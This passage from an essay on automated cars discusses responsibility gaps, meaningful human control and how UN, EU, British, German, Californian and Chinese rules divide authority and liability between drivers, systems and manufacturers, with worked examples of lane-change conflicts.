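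The second premise is more plausible for Matthias's lift than for most cars. A planner with a fixed cost function follows a formula that engineers wrote. A trained model is harder to predict, but a carmaker can stop training it before release, test it and control any later updates. Nobody could have predicted this ladder, but an engineer could easily predict that the sensors would eventually miss some driver's good reason for leaving her lane. Matthias denies that statistical knowledge helps, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that this one will. But blame doesn't usually depend on a guarantee. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is to blame when a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't have predicted which one would.

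Sparrow accepts something similar for existing weapons. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Today's cars seem closer to the artillery than to his imaginary aircraft.

### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. If a harm was a pure accident, nobody ought to be to blame for it, so the fourth premise is false in that case. Otherwise, somebody is indirectly to blame, so the second premise is false.

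Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare two human drivers. A sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzled her may be blameless, however terrible the result. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is still indirectly to blame because he could have decided not to drive. Someone who was nowhere near the crash, such as a saboteur or a negligent engineer, can also be indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people overlook indirect blame because they imagine a human in the machine's place and ask how much blame that human would deserve. They suggest that a young child would often be a better comparison, since nobody sees a gap in responsibility when a toddler breaks a vase.

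They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so blame can't be fitting when nobody can be blamed. This argument seems less convincing, because Sparrow could restate his complaint without the contradiction. He could say that it is bad to let machines kill people when nobody will be answerable. That is a reason not to use the machines, and it doesn't require anyone to blame the blameless. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) has since proposed replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

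In Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view, people should worry about *control gaps*. A machine has a control gap if its ability to handle situations properly falls so far short of its power to affect people that it exposes them to a morally unacceptable risk. The gap can exist for years without causing an accident. A car that resists its driver's steering while dirt covers its rear sensor has a control gap even on an empty road.

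Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. They can give people better control over the machine, add safety barriers or restrict where it operates. In theory, they could also make the machine a moral agent, but nobody can currently do that for a car.

This approach gives engineers something to do before anyone gets hurt, but it depends on how much risk is acceptable, which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp leave open. They say the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, so a car that makes fewer mistakes than a human driver may still have a control gap. Two regulators who disagree about how many needless stops are worth one prevented crash could also disagree about whether a particular car has a control gap.

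### People in charge of machines

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejects the second premise because he thinks it exaggerates how independent machines are. An automated car pursues its goals within rules, supervised by people who can stop it or take over. Nyholm regards this as a collaboration in which people are in charge, so he would assign responsibility much as we do when one person supervises another. He also points out that a machine's unpredictability doesn't by itself excuse the person using it. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device, knowing that it behaves randomly, is responsible for the harm it does.

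It is not always clear who is in charge. Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February, the company accepted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the driver's seat. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Yet both companies later promised to improve their cars, so both evidently had some control over how their cars would behave.

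Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise these machines but denies that this makes the machines collaborators. He thinks people use them as instruments, much as they use animals, and are responsible for them on that basis. For the lane change, which person is responsible matters more than whether the car is an instrument or a collaborator. A driver can hardly supervise a car that is blocking her and that she cannot override. For those few seconds, the people in charge are those at the manufacturer who decided to let the car do this.

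### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's claims that neither the programmers nor the machine can be blamed, but they reject the first premise. They propose that a president or general agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without controlling it. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to a ship's captain answering for her officers as part of her job. Under their proposal, the military shouldn't use the weapon if nobody agrees to take the blame.

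A carmaker could do something similar by having a named executive sign for each function that can overrule a driver. The executive would then have a strong reason to read the test results. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke also rely on someone accepting responsibility in advance. In their account, a user who lends a machine her right to act must answer for what it does.

However, agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. An insurer that agrees to pay for fire damage isn't to blame for the fire. If the executive had insisted on thorough tests and the car still hurt someone in a way nobody expected, punishing her would be unfair even though she had consented. If she had signed without reading the test results, she would deserve blame for her carelessness, with or without the agreement. The agreement would be more useful for settling who has to investigate, apologise and pay than for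 settling who deserves blame.

Champagne and Tonkens stress that the agreement also has to be informed and voluntary. A driver who taps "accept" on a screen because the car won't start otherwise hasn't seen the test results and can't change the software.

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) repeats a list of four gaps in responsibility from earlier work. One is that there may be nobody to blame. The others are that citizens may be unable to get an explanation for a public body's decision, that people may find it harder to make sense of their own conduct and explain it to each other, and that designers and users may not realise what obligations they have. With the executive's signature, the injured driver would have somebody to blame but still no explanation of why the car had stopped her.

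### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would rather prevent these gaps by designing machines differently. They use the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners in that debate feared that merely having a person in the loop would not be enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to both understand what it can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

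Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the idea to dual-mode cars, which either a person or the machine can drive. They count the driver, the roads and the rules of traffic as parts of the system, so the relevant reasons are not only the driver's. They rank reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. Applied to the lane change, the ranking looks roughly like this:

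| Kind of reason | Who usually has it | In the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | The driver | Turn the wheel |
| Plan | The driver | Get home unhurt |
| Law or social norm | Legislators and society | Don't drive into other people |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an illustration, that a car should follow the driver's immediate intention unless it conflicts with a plan or norm further down the scale. A society that cared more about individual freedom could choose a different rule. In one example, Lucy is driving home in thick fog, and her car steers around a wreck she hasn't seen. It overrides her intention to go straight on but serves her plan to get home. In another, John sees the wreck and wants to drive past it. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. They do not insist that cars should do this, and many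 people would probably not buy a car that did, even if they would be glad of one like Lucy's.

Their rule lets the car stay in its lane when the driver has simply not noticed the faster vehicle. It helps much less when there is also a ladder in the road. Her plan to get home unhurt is then a reason against both staying in the lane and leaving it, so the car would have to know which danger was greater.

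Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the Tesla crash of May 2016 as an example of a driver who had a working override but lacked meaningful control. The car had a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road while it drove. According to them, the car tracked his immediate intentions, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time, but it did not track his plan to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry or recognise that he wasn't ready to intervene. A better system might have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road after he ignored its warnings.

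It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. Tracing requires the same person or group to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. The name "autopilot" may have led the driver to overestimate the system, and he may also have overestimated his own ability to take over. Tesla presumably knew the system's limits better than he did, but insisted that he was responsible.

Automation makes it easier for a driver to stop paying attention, so it is reasonable to expect an automated car to cope when he does. One can say this in reply to the objection that almost every crash would count as a failure of tracking, since hardly anyone plans to crash and even a car with no automation keeps going if its driver falls asleep. It is also why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think more automation can sometimes mean *more* human control. A car that recognised an inattentive driver and stopped safely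 would serve his reasons better than one that waited for him to brake.

### From philosophy to engineering requirements

An engineer can't build a car from the two conditions alone. Calvert and colleagues point out that takeover times vary widely, so a manufacturer or lawmakers may expect a driver to take control when she can't realistically do so. A requirement therefore has to specify what a real person can do in the time available.

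In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to provide principles that engineers could apply to any autonomous system. He compares work on weapons, driving and healthcare, and proposes a framework that breaks a system into its components and links them to the people who can influence the system. For a car, these people range from the driver, who is closest to its behaviour, to designers, regulators and society.

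Calvert draws on several earlier methods. One, from driving research, scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Another makes designers plan for updates, because a regulator or designer usually controls a car by changing it over time, while a driver can improve her control through training and experience. Weapons researchers have proposed if-then rules for what a person must do when a machine has a particular task in a particular place. For the lane change, such a rule might be that if there are roadworks ahead or the rear sensors disagree, the car may only warn and the driver decides.

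Tracing seems easier to turn into a requirement than tracking. A manufacturer can test whether drivers know that the car may resist them and how hard they must push to overcome it. If one driver in five doesn't know, the manufacturer can change the design or the training. But tracking depends on the driver's reasons, and nobody can list all the reasons she might have for leaving her lane.

Scores could also be misleading if one person's high score offset another's low score. The score of an engineer who understood the software perfectly might then make up for that of a driver who didn't understand it at all. That would allow the division of knowledge and responsibility that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object to in the Tesla case.

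### The moral crumple zone

A person with a lot of responsibility and little control may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand.

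The prosecution over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe partly fits this description. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and nobody else faced criminal charges. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

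The operator deserved some of the blame, because her job was to watch the road and she was streaming a television show instead. If the courts had let her off because Uber had also behaved badly, other operators might have taken their duty less seriously.

Uber's decisions about braking and staffing had left Herzberg with no protection except the safety driver's attention. In Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's terms, the car had a control gap on every test drive, and the people who could have closed it were at least indirectly to blame.

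Blame isn't a fixed quantity, so the operator's guilt doesn't reduce anyone else's. Criminal courts tend to obscure this because a prosecutor can show a jury what one person did in the last six seconds much more easily than prove that a particular manager committed a crime when many people contributed to a design over several years. The operator therefore fits Elish's description mainly because she was the only person to face charges.

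Ordinary drivers could be in a worse position than the operator, who was trained and paid to supervise the car. They may get the blame for not responding to a takeover demand that came too late.

### Four questions for each decision

A manufacturer can reduce this risk by assigning responsibility before it sells the car. For each decision that the car may make, it should ask who could foresee a mistake, who could prevent it, who profits from the function and who pays when it goes wrong. It should do this for each function separately, because an owner who is responsible for cleaning a sensor isn't responsible for how the software handles a ladder. Where the answer is a company, it should name a job or a team within the company. Some plausible answers are:

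| Decision | Who could foresee a mistake | Who could prevent it | Who profits | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a lane change | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, driver and other road users | Manufacturer |
| Resist a lane change, but yield to a firm push | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and the driver if she knows how to override | The same people | Manufacturer, and the driver's insurer if she was careless |
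| Demand that the driver take over | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and the driver if she has enough time | Manufacturer and driver | Manufacturer if the time was too short, otherwise the driver's insurer |
| Stop a robotaxi in the street | Company that runs it | The same company and its software supplier | The company and its passengers | The company |

The first two questions are about who had foresight and control, so they mainly concern blame. In the Tempe case, the answers would have included the engineers who added the braking delay, the managers who removed the second operator, and the operator herself. The manufacturer should also record what each of these people knew at the time. Otherwise, after a crash, the danger will seem more obvious than it was.

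The other two questions help when nobody is to blame. Suppose the manufacturer tested its lane-blocking function thoroughly, and it prevents a hundred injuries for every one it causes. The driver who broke her arm was unlucky, and it would be unfair to make her pay for an injury caused by a function that mostly protects other people. The manufacturer can compensate her and spread the cost over the price of its cars.

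Another way to spread the cost is to make all users of automated cars share it through compulsory insurance or a tax, a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that Nyholm discusses. They worry that holding manufacturers responsible would discourage the development of a technology that could save many lives. They also think it would be unfair to single out the few users whose cars happen to hurt someone, since every user imposes the same kind of risk. But if manufacturers paid nothing, they would have less reason to fix their mistakes. An insurer could partly solve this by recovering its costs from a manufacturer whose design was at fault.

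Nyholm adds that an insurance payment may not satisfy people who want someone to be punished, a problem the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". That wish is understandable, but it doesn't justify punishing someone who did nothing wrong. An injured person can still reasonably demand an explanation and a change to the design, and the manufacturer should decide in advance who will provide them.

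Even before a crash, a person is in a moral crumple zone if she would have to pay for a mistake she could not have foreseen or prevented, and does not profit from the function. The manufacturer should then change the design or the contract before it sells the car.

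## What traffic law now lets machines decide

A manufacturer can't assign responsibility entirely as it likes, because traffic law has already assigned much of it. Until recently, the law gave nearly all of it to the driver.

### A driver at all times

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The sentence on control also covers people guiding animals, so its drafters were probably not thinking of software. Read literally, the control requirement rules out a car that blocks its driver's steering for even three seconds.

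A treaty amendment that took effect in March 2016 allowed systems that help or correct a driver. Such a system is compatible with the driver's duty if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore doesn't guarantee drivers an override, and the officials and engineers who write the technical rules decide whether to require one.

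Another amendment, Article 34 *bis*, has applied since July 2022. Under it, a vehicle satisfies the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with national law on how such vehicles may operate. This holds only inside the country concerned, so a car that may drive itself in Germany needs separate permission in France. The article lets a vehicle operate without a human driver but doesn't give the system a driver's legal position. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that European countries also use type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before people can use it on the road.

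### The American letter to Google

The United States never joined the 1968 convention, but its vehicle standards raised a similar problem. They defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and Google wanted to build a car without a steering control. In a letter of 4 February 2016, the chief counsel of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, agreed to treat Google's self-driving system as the driver. He reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

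The letter only interpreted vehicle standards, although headlines announced that computers could qualify as drivers. Where a standard required a warning light visible to the driver, for example, Google could now argue that the information had to reach the software. But the braking standard required a pedal that the driver worked by foot, so Google still needed an exemption or a change in the rule.

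None of this gave the software a right for its own sake. In Hohfeld's terms, nobody owed it a duty. Similarly, a building code might accept a smoke alarm in place of a night watchman without anyone owing a duty to the alarm.

The letter touches on authority where it describes Google's concern that occupants with a steering wheel or pedals might try to override the system and make the car less safe. Without those controls, the system's decision stands whenever the two disagree, and a passenger who sees a danger the sensors missed can do very little about it.

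The United States still had no binding federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by a law firm. NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance in July and will accept them until July 2027.

### Who wins under Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed international rules on conflicts between driver and machine. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives the car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. According to the introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". The numbered paragraphs give the driver less freedom to override, at least in the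 version that took effect in January 2023.

| Situation | What the driver does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Deliberately uses the off switch while in control of the steering | Switches off |
| Ordinary driving | Holds the wheel and steers firmly for long enough | Yields and switches off |
| Ordinary driving | Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | Lets the car slow, stays on and demands that she take over |
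| Ordinary driving | Turns on the indicator | Demands that she take over |
| Transition demand or minimal risk manoeuvre | Takes hold of the wheel while attentive | Switches off |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Tries to switch the system off | May delay until the danger of collision has passed |
| The driver's own input creates an imminent risk of collision | Steers, brakes or accelerates | May reduce or suppress the effect |
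| Severe failure of the car or the system | Tries to override or switch off | Follows a strategy that the manufacturer has declared and an approved testing body has assessed |

Paragraph 6.2.5.3 lets the system delay a switch-off, and paragraph 6.3.6 lets it suppress a driver's input. The second applies "notwithstanding" the ordinary rules on override, so it takes priority over them. A driver can therefore override the system at almost any time, but perhaps not during the few seconds when the driver's input conflicts with the system's response to a collision risk.

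Paragraph 6.3.6 goes further than SAE International's description of Level 3, in which the system disengages as soon as the person asks. It uses the word "may", so it permits a manufacturer to build hard protection into the car but doesn't require it.

#### The lane change in numbers

Suppose the system is driving at 110 km/h behind a slow lorry, and a vehicle in the next lane is approaching 10 metres per second faster. Regulation 157 limits when the system may move over by itself. It should try not to make the other vehicle brake at all. If that is unavoidable and national traffic rules aren't more specific, the gap it needs is

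$$d = B\,\Delta v + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2A} + C\,v$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the other vehicle is going. The formula assumes that the other driver keeps her speed for $B$ seconds after the car starts to cross the line and then brakes at $A$ metres per second squared. She must never come closer than the distance the car covers in $C$ seconds. For an ordinary lane change, $A$ is 3, $C$ is 1, and $B$ is 0.4 if the system has already spent a second moving sideways with the other vehicle in full view. The gap is then 4 + 16.7 + 30.6, or about 51 metres.

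If the other vehicle is 40 metres behind, the system must stay in its lane. But the driver can take the wheel and move over, and the system has to let her unless it detects an imminent collision. The law thus lets her take a risk that the system may not. If the vehicle is only 12 metres behind, the system may suppress her steering.

The rules also allow a smaller gap when the car has a stronger reason to move. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, a system heading for a slower lane or the hard shoulder may assume braking of 3.7 metres per second squared and leave half a second instead of one. In the same traffic, it would need a gap of about 33 metres. The regulation therefore balances the danger in the next lane against the reason for leaving the current one, which Inagaki and Sheridan's model does not do.

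When a collision becomes "imminent" is less clear. The definition covers any collision that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. That works well for a stationary lorry ahead, but braking doesn't help a car that is about to pull out in front of a faster vehicle coming from behind. Manufacturers therefore have to decide how close that vehicle must be before the system may block the driver.

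The case is harder when there is a ladder in the road. A system that has detected the ladder must avoid it whenever it can do so safely without causing another collision, but it may swerve across the line only if that is at least as safe as braking. If the system has detected the vehicle behind but not the ladder, paragraph 6.3.6 appears to let it hold the driver in her lane even when she is steering around the ladder, because the permission depends on the risk her steering creates, not on her reason for steering.

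#### Attention and time

The force and time a driver needs to override the steering must depend partly on whether she is attentive, so one who grabs the wheel while looking at her phone may have to push harder or for longer than one who is watching the road. This soft protection fits the experiments on takeovers fairly well. But the test of attention is weak, because the system can count a driver as attentive if she is either looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, someone who looked ahead and never noticed the vehicles behind her would have passed.

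When the system needs the driver to take over, it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is longer than drivers usually get in experiments but shorter than the average time people in Tomzig and colleagues' study needed after a nap. Regulators tried to address sleep by requiring the system to check for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it must warn the driver at once and, within another 15 seconds, demand that she take over. Even so, 55 seconds can pass between the last sign that she is awake and the start of the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost two kilometres in that time, although the system would still be driving.

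When a driver switches off the lane-keeping system, emergency braking and emergency steering must stay on if the car has them. The car may also reduce its steering help gradually, so that the driver gets used to steering again. The car may therefore still correct a driver who has just taken back control.

### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

The rules are different when the system only assists the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires Level 2 systems to work "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". If the driver ignores warnings to pay attention, the system brings the car to a stop, but it does so because she has not responded.

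Some of these systems can start a lane change by themselves. They must be designed to follow national traffic rules when they do, but the driver is responsible for the result, just as she is when she starts the manoeuvre herself. The same car could offer both kinds of function. With one switched on, it might be allowed to suppress her steering on the motorway, and with the other it might have to let her override it, so she has good reason to want a clear display of which is active.

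In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, the ETSC, a European road safety group, criticised wider rules that UN officials endorsed in January 2026. The rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel while the system drives. Frank Mütze, the group's automation specialist, objected that the driver "remains 100% legally responsible" for everything the car does.

One can defend the rules by saying that the driver keeps full authority, so her responsibility doesn't exceed it. But the HAVEit engineers also required that nobody have more authority than ability. According to Regulation 171, drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less, and the monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but can't directly detect whether a driver is mentally disengaged. A driver whose attention has drifted because she trusts the system is close to what Elish calls a moral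 crumple zone.

### Regulation 185 and the careful driver

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems in general. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, such as Japan and European Union members. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the template, and must give its reasons if it decides it can't.

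Regulation 185 can't bind anyone before the end of January 2027. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation counts as legally adopted only if no more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

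The new text's central requirement is that a system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 contains many numerical limits. The new text relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the UN's session reports. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it, and the guidance doesn't favour any one method.

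This flexibility suits systems as different as a motorway pilot and a robotaxi, but it also means two manufacturers could choose different careful drivers and both pass. The standard also compares the machine with an imaginary driver, whereas a conflict over a lane change involves a real one. A system that meets the standard is probably a better judge than a drunk driver, but the standard gives no reason to prefer it to a careful and competent driver who has seen the ladder.

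#### Asking for the wheel back

Regulation 185 distinguishes features that need a person ready to take over from features that don't, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. With the first kind, the system must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if she isn't there or doesn't respond. One example of a safeguard against misuse, according to Inside Global Tech, is disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. A person could then no longer use those controls to override the system "at any time".

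Whether a system must switch off when somebody asks is still in dispute. At a working group meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC warned that people could misread the text as requiring the system to start handing over whenever a user asked. According to the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, they proposed these changes:

- A system that needs no person in reserve would start to hand over only if it judged that the user was available to drive.
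- During a handover, the system would reduce its control gradually as the user took over. It could increase it again if the car became unsafe.
- If the user still wasn't suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would end the handover. It could carry on driving if she had asked for the wheel herself, and otherwise would bring the car to a safe state.
- The system would promptly inform her that it had ended the handover, and why.

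If countries adopt these proposals, a machine will have explicit authority to take back control that it has begun to give up, which is machine-initiated trading of authority. The last proposal also addresses a weakness in simple refusals, because a user who knows why the car refused can do something about it, such as taking off her sunglasses. But the proposals don't specify what a user can do if the car has misjudged her and she has seen a danger that it missed.

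#### Police, remote staff and unfinished work

Under the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a system needs strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and other road-safety agents, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a road. Instead of carrying out an instruction itself, the system may hand over to a person in the car, or the manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive. Under a later draft on GlobalAutoRegs, switching the system off so that one of these methods can work is also an acceptable response. This may be slow if the car is empty and an ambulance is waiting behind it.

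The working group left remote assistance, switching off and the change from automated driving to driver assistance for a later phase. Its members hadn't agreed on separate definitions of remote "intervention" and remote "interaction", and a further draft on GlobalAutoRegs treats the two as synonyms. In October, Britain suggested considering what a system should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, a problem Waymo's cars had during the San Francisco power cut. Japan asked the group to examine systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, because investigators may struggle to establish why such a system crashed. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the final drafts of this phase.

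The European Commission has amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, partly to align them with the UN's. The Commission's rules don't require these vehicles to monitor whether a driver is available, because the vehicles don't depend on one.

### How national laws move the driver's duties

The UN rules govern how manufacturers build and test vehicles. They mostly leave countries to decide who pays or faces prosecution when something goes wrong. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Countries have taken different approaches to this.

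In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how an approved vehicle drives. Someone who sits where she could drive while the vehicle drives itself is a "user-in-charge". She can't be guilty of an offence arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding, but she still has other duties, such as making sure it is insured. If nobody in the vehicle needs to be ready to drive, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing it.

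The user-in-charge loses her protection if she takes control, or if she ignores a transition demand until the time runs out, so the quality of the demand is very important. The joint report that led to the Act, by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, discussed giving her a clear signal to more than one of the senses and enough time to understand the traffic around her.

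Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the software before she gets paid. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 received royal assent in May of that year, but most of the scheme needs further regulations. The government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 and plans to offer permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

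Under Germany's 2017 rules, a person who switches on a Level 3 system remains the driver even while the system steers. She may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must take over without delay when the system signals her to or when it is obvious that she should. In 2021, Germany also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously.

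If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve or reject. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state instead. But the supervisor or the passengers can switch off the automated driving at any time, and the vehicle then stops safely.

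German law sometimes requires a machine to disobey a person, but the manufacturer has the duty to build a vehicle that does so. The wording of the law gives the machine no special status either. *Automated vehicles* notes that the German rules call the system "technical equipment". The vehicle's registered keeper is generally liable for the harm it causes, even if the keeper was not careless, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

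An injured person may also have a claim against the manufacturer. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since 1 July 2026, state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department, the agency that issues the permits. The notice may prove more useful than an ordinary traffic fine, because a pattern of illegal U-turns is probably a software problem, and the department can restrict or suspend a permit.

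The same law gives emergency officials some authority over whole fleets. They can send a message that marks out an area, and the manufacturer must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The scheme therefore depends on the manufacturer's communications working during the emergency.

A 2026 Chinese draft would, if adopted, make the carmaker liable when a Level 3 system is driving. This would shift responsibility away from the person more clearly than German law does, since in Germany the person remains the driver. It would also give carmakers a strong reason to record exactly when the system was on and when it signaled the driver to take over. China has been moving cautiously, approving two Level 3 models in December 2025 for limited use on particular roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at a UN meeting in January 2026 described national rules based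 on the UN template but with more detailed requirements.

### Machines that restrain or refuse a driver

Regulation 157 doesn't apply to the original lane change, because the driver is driving. In the European Union, the General Safety Regulation of 2019 does. Since July 2024, it has required every new car to have automatic emergency braking and an emergency lane-keeping system, which can correct the steering when the car is leaving its lane. The driver must be able to override both. The detailed rules for lane keeping limit the force she needs to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms.

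Lane-keeping systems mainly deal with drivers who drift out of their lane by mistake, and the law doesn't require them to stop every dangerous lane change. When they do resist, they have to offer soft protection. European law therefore resolves the same conflict differently depending on who was driving beforehand. If the person was driving, she can push through the resistance. If a Regulation 157 system was driving, it may suppress her steering. This is a sensible starting point, since a person who has been driving is more likely to know what is around her than one who has just looked up from a film. It will sometimes be wrong, because a driver may be distracted or a passenger may be watching the road.

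The same EU law requires speed assistance in new cars. The car reads signs or uses a map to find the speed limit, and responds when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or an automatic reduction in engine power. The driver can always go faster by pressing the accelerator. She can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

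The machine has to yield even to a driver who is breaking the law. The override doesn't give her a liberty to speed, in Hohfeld's sense, and she is still liable for the fine. But cameras sometimes read the sign on a slip road as if it applied to the motorway, and a car that suddenly refused to go faster than 50 km/h there would be dangerous. The override protects people from such mistakes, but it also lets some drivers ignore the machine when it is right.

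The United States has legislated for a stronger kind of restraint on impaired drivers. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that can passively detect impairment and "prevent or limit" driving. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Carmakers don't have to fit the technology until two or three years after NHTSA issues that rule.

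Accuracy is the main difficulty. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers are impaired at the start of 5,000 out of a million journeys. A system that detected 95% of them would stop 4,750. If it also wrongly flagged one sober driver in a thousand, it would stop another 995, so about one refusal in six would be a mistake. Most of those sober drivers would only be late for work, but one might be fleeing a wildfire or a violent husband.

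The ignition locks that Shneiderman approves of are easier to justify when a court has ordered one for a convicted drunk driver. The American mandate would apply to everybody. That could still be fair, because nobody has a right to drive drunk, and it could save many lives. But the words "prevent or limit" also allow a gentler design than blocking the car completely. The car could move at low speed, or let a driver override the block once and record the override. A drunk driver could use that override too, so NHTSA would have to decide how many more deaths it would accept to avoid stranding sober people.

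The table shows how the law divides some of these decisions. Liability depends partly on national law and on whether anyone was careless, so the last column gives the usual starting point.

| Decision | Who may make it | Who may override it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist a driver who is leaving her lane (EU) | The car | The driver, with at most 50 newtons of force | The driver or her insurer, and the manufacturer if the system was defective |
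| Suppress the driver's steering while a Regulation 157 system is driving | The system, if it detects that her input creates an imminent risk of collision | Nobody, while the risk lasts | In Britain the insurer pays first, and in Germany the keeper is liable |
| Change lane with driver assistance (Regulation 171) | The driver, or the system in some designs | The driver, at any time | The driver |
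| Return control when a user asks (Regulation 185, not yet in force) | The system, after checking the user | Still under negotiation | National law decides |
| Break a traffic rule to pass an obstacle (Germany, no driver) | The technical supervisor | The vehicle, if the manoeuvre would endanger people | The keeper, and the supervisor if careless |
| Choose a robotaxi's route through an emergency area (California) | The company's system | Emergency officials, through the company | The company, if its fault causes harm |
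| Exceed the speed limit (EU) | The driver can, but has no right to | Nobody, since the car may only warn or resist | The driver |
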